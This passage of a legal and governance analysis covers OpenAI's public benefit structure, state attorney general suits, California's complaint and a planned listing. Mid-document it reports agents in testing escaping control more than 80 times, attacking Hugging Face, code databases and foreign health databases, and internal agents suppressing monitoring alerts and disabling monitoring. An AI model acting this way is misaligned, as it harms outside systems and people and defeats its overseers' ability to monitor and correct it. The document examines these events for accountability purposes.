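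Delaware's public benefit corporation statute lets shareholders sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit only if they together own at least 2% of the shares. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% was worth about $17 billion. The nonprofit and Microsoft qualify easily, but few others can. Once a company is listed, holders of $2 million of its shares can sue. The 50 or so organisations in the EyesOnOpenAI coalition could reach that threshold by investing $40,000 each. A hedge fund that thought the directors were too cautious could also buy enough shares to sue.

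Either group would face a standard that is lenient toward directors. Directors satisfy the statute if they are well informed, have no personal interest in the outcome, and do not make a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. OpenAI directors who own shares in the company's suppliers could have trouble meeting the second condition.

California can also enforce SB 53, a 2025 law that requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. OpenAI published a "Frontier Governance Framework" in May 2026 to comply with this law and with European rules, so it wrote much of the standard that the state can hold it to under SB 53. Not For Private Gain found the new framework weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. It omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a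 critical level of danger, and it says OpenAI "may" seek outside views, while the older document commits the company to work with outside testers. It also deals mainly with models that OpenAI has released, but the July attack on Hugging Face came from models in testing.

### Investigations and suits by the states

Florida sued first. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* reports that the state's complaint of 1 June 2026 is more than 80 pages long and brings ten counts against Altman and five OpenAI entities, including the nonprofit. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation, damages, the surrender of profits and an order changing OpenAI's conduct. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI put speed and commercial gain ahead of users' safety, ignored experts' warnings, and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe.

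Ten days later, The Wall Street Journal reported that 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI together. New York served a subpoena the next day. The subpoena covered advertising, efforts to keep users engaged, health data, the treatment of minors and older people, and internal policies, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and was cooperating.

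By mid-November at least eight states had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. They allege that it harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and has coached people to hurt themselves or others, Boone reports. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

These suits are about a product, and the states could bring similar ones against any company that sells a chatbot, but they also bear on OpenAI's commitments. OpenAI's promise about teenagers in the October 2025 agreement is so vague that consumer law probably gives officials a better case. The suits could also force OpenAI to hand over internal documents, including any that show whether the Safety and Security Committee considered the risks to young users.

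The Hugging Face attack led to further inquiries. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California Attorney General Bonta also opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

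Bonta's office was already investigating OpenAI for another reason. Orson Aguilar and Bracy wrote on 22 July, the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, that the office had confirmed an ongoing investigation in reply to their public records request. The subject of the investigation is not public, so it could concern the nonprofit, ChatGPT or both.

### California's complaint of 16 November

Bonta sued the nonprofit and the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that the suit appears to be the first by a US state over the attack.

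California Attorney General Bonta focuses on how OpenAI tests its models. He alleges that when OpenAI trains and tests experimental models, it deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards that it builds into its public ones. OpenAI told the public that this testing was strictly controlled and constantly overseen, but Bonta alleges that it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing when it had evidence that its defences were too weak. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames a culture that puts growth and fast development first.

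He also describes a wider pattern. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure isn't broken down by severity, but some cases were plainly serious. The complaint lists attacks on databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. Bonta also cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, as Boone notes.

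Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. He alleges that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

The total of the $2,500 penalties depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents were a violation, each of the two defendants would owe $200,000. If each Californian whom OpenAI had misled counted as a violation, and there were ten million of them, the maximum would be $25 billion per defendant. Judges have wide discretion and would be unlikely to go that far.

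The public nuisance claim could matter more than the penalties. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, and a court can order whoever caused it to remedy it. California courts used this theory to make paint manufacturers pay for removing lead paint from homes. A judge could order OpenAI to run monitors on every dangerous test, which the Safety and Security Committee could have required before the attack. But the lead paint was already in people's homes, while much of the danger in this case lies in future tests, so Bonta will have to persuade the court that the risk is serious enough to count as a nuisance now.

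OpenAI replied that every major laboratory has identified the same problem. This may help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but it also helps Bonta, because a company cannot easily call an attack unforeseeable if the whole industry knew of the problem. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, added that the company had created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, which the court can test against what OpenAI handed over.

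### Why Bonta used general laws

The complaint's caption cites only the unfair-competition law and the public nuisance law. Bonta does not mention charity law, the October 2025 agreement or the Safety and Security Committee in his opening allegations. He writes that AI developers are responsible for working safely "like any business". The unfair-competition law covers any "unlawful" practice, so he could still use it to allege a breach of charity law.

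Bonta has good practical reasons for this choice. The agreement binds only the nonprofit, sets no penalties, and deals mostly with who makes safety decisions and what they may consider. To show a breach of the mission-only rule, he would need evidence of the directors' reasoning, and he complains that OpenAI has not even given him a full list of incidents. Under the unfair-competition law, he can instead rely on the difference between what OpenAI told the public and what it did. OpenAI has already admitted that some of its monitors did not run on the tests that led to the attack.

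Different lawyers may also be part of the reason. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the agreement for Bonta's office, is not among the eight state lawyers named beneath him on the complaint.

Bonta responded to the first serious safety failure after the 2025 agreement by suing under laws that would apply equally to a competitor with no charity above it. His choice suggests that the terms he negotiated, which were designed to give the nonprofit authority over the company, were not the best tool for this case. It is also some evidence that OpenAI's unusual structure adds less to public enforcement than the attorneys general suggested when they approved it. It doesn't show that they consider the agreement worthless, because Bonta could use documents from this suit to bring a charity case later, and the agreement expressly preserves both sides' rights in other litigation (¶23).

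One of Bonta's allegations already comes close to describing a breach of the agreement. OpenAI promised to supply "timely information about its operations" for regular meetings with his office (¶18). If it withheld what it knew about dozens of incidents, he could argue that it broke this promise too, though OpenAI would answer that the clause covers the agenda of those meetings, not responses to a subpoena.

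Bonta's suit also seeks money from the nonprofit, although in a charity case he would normally try to recover money for it. If the company pays, the nonprofit's shares lose some of their value. He could reduce the problem by seeking most of the money from the company and asking the court to order changes from both.

Some campaigners want him to reconsider the agreement. Teri Olle, a member of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, said in a statement published by the Economic Security Project that he should "revisit his agreement with OpenAI" because of the coming listing and the new evidence from Musk's trial. The coalition asked him to judge whether the nonprofit's governance protects its assets from conflicts of interest.

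### The planned listing

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed draft papers with the SEC for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It said the offering "may be a while" because some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company" (Oelofse, 2026, *OpenAI files IPO paperwork, eyes stock market debut*).

Reports give two reasons for the delay since then. In late June, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year on safety grounds, saying in an interview that it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" (quoted in Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). Both reasons may be true, since OpenAI would also struggle to get a good price so soon after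 its agents attacked another business.

OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). In the meantime, it is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had wanted $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors offered less. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026), relaying reports by the Financial Times and The Information, puts OpenAI's operating loss at about $13.5 billion in the third quarter and its cash burn at up to $45 billion for the year. At that rate, $20 billion would last about five months. OpenAI also has the $122 billion that investors committed in March, so it does not have to list immediately, but it cannot keep losing money at this pace without a very large new source of funding.

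### Whether the nonprofit's control would survive

The California agreement does not end the nonprofit's control when the company lists. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors through its Class N shares, which it would keep however many ordinary shares the company sold. If the public bought new shares amounting to 5% of the enlarged company, the nonprofit's stake would shrink from 26% to 24.7%, but it could still appoint the directors. OpenAI would also need the nonprofit's written approval to sell most kinds of shares with a vote in choosing directors.

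Other companies have listed with similar arrangements. The founders of Google and Meta kept control through special shares. A charitable trust that supports a Pennsylvania school has controlled the chocolate maker Hershey since 1918, though Hershey's shares trade publicly. When the trust tried to sell the company in 2002, the state's attorney general persuaded a court to stop the sale. Hershey is a close precedent for OpenAI, although Aguilar and Bracy call OpenAI the first charity of its legal type to take a company it controls public. The Hershey case is encouraging for anyone who hopes an attorney general will act.

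The Safety and Security Committee's powers should also survive a listing. Its right to approve safety decisions comes from a contract between the nonprofit and the company, and selling shares to the public would not change the parties to that contract. But the contract is private, so outsiders can't rule out a term that takes effect on a listing. Not For Private Gain therefore asked OpenAI to confirm that both the contract and the Class N powers would continue.

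The nonprofit's control is well protected against accidental loss, but less protected against the more serious danger that its directors agree to trade it away a little at a time. The banks selling the shares may tell OpenAI that investors would pay more for a simpler company, and nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. California would get notice before the nonprofit weakened the Class N shares or the committee's authority, and Bonta or his successor could then sue.

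### What public shareholders would expect

A listing could weaken the nonprofit's control without changing any of its legal powers. If the committee delayed an important model by three months and OpenAI's shares fell 5% in a day, shareholders would lose about $62 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and everyone could see why. The nonprofit's stake would lose about $16 billion, many times what it plans to give away in a year. Employees paid in shares would also lose money, and the November 2023 crisis showed how much influence employees have over a board.

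Shareholders in a private company can lose as much as those in a listed one, but the loss takes longer to appear and fewer people notice it. The mission-only rule forbids the company's directors to consider the share price when they decide a safety question, but nobody can stop them from knowing it. The directors could also avoid a public fall in the price by asking the committee for more time before it made a formal decision, or by not raising a doubtful case with it.

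Altman told Fortune that OpenAI felt no pressure to list. In June, OpenAI said that some plans are easier for a private company. That statement is a more useful guide, because in it OpenAI accepts that public shareholders would make a difference.

But shareholders who buy in 2027 will have had a chance to read about the nonprofit's powers first. Robert Bartlett, a professor of law and business at Stanford, told LAist that the restructuring should help make a listing possible but is also meant to give the committee a "pretty active role". If the prospectus warns investors that the committee may halt a profitable model, they will find it hard to challenge such a decision in court. A listing would also make it easier for the nonprofit to sell shares, so it could depend less on OpenAI's share price while keeping its right to appoint the directors.

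Stock exchanges have rules on independent directors, but these would probably not settle the dispute over OpenAI's board. Because the nonprofit chooses all the directors, OpenAI could claim the exemptions that exchanges give to controlled companies, although it would still need an independent audit committee. The usual tests of independence also suit OpenAI poorly. On Nasdaq, a director who runs one of the company's customers fails automatically only if that customer's payments exceed 5% of the company's revenue or $200,000, whichever is higher. Radar Digital reports that OpenAI expects revenue of $35 billion in 2026, so a customer could pay it $1.7 billion that year and stay under the limit.

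### What OpenAI would have to disclose

A listing would give the public more information about OpenAI than it has ever had. OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts, describe the main risks to investors, and attach its most important contracts. Those would very likely include the contract behind the committee's approval right, so outsiders could finally read how that contract defines "safety and security". Companies may black out terms that are both commercially sensitive and unimportant to investors, but OpenAI would struggle to argue that a right to halt its products is unimportant.

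After a listing, OpenAI would also have to report large dealings with businesses in which its directors and executives have a significant interest. This rule generally does not cover someone whose only interest is owning less than 10% of the other business. Greg Brockman's and Adam D'Angelo's shares in the chipmaker Cerebras could fall below that limit and stay undisclosed.

Aguilar and Bracy want the SEC to use its review of the filing to get more disclosure from OpenAI. In a letter, their coalition asked the SEC to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI had fully disclosed the risks in its governance and what they could cost investors. They also object to an SEC proposal to require less disclosure from the most valuable companies that list. The SEC can hold up a share sale until it is satisfied with the disclosures, so the core of their request is realistic. But its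 job is to make sure investors know what they are buying, so it cannot refuse a listing on the grounds that the nonprofit is too weak or received too little in the restructuring, provided OpenAI discloses those problems.

The stop-and-assist commitment would be a good test of the SEC's review, since any investor would want to know whether OpenAI might one day stop competing. If OpenAI still means to keep the promise, it should tell investors when it might apply and what it could cost them. If OpenAI instead calls the promise only a general principle, the attorneys general will have a written statement to compare with the Charter. Under the SEC's usual rules, OpenAI must make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors, which would give both attorneys general little time to object.
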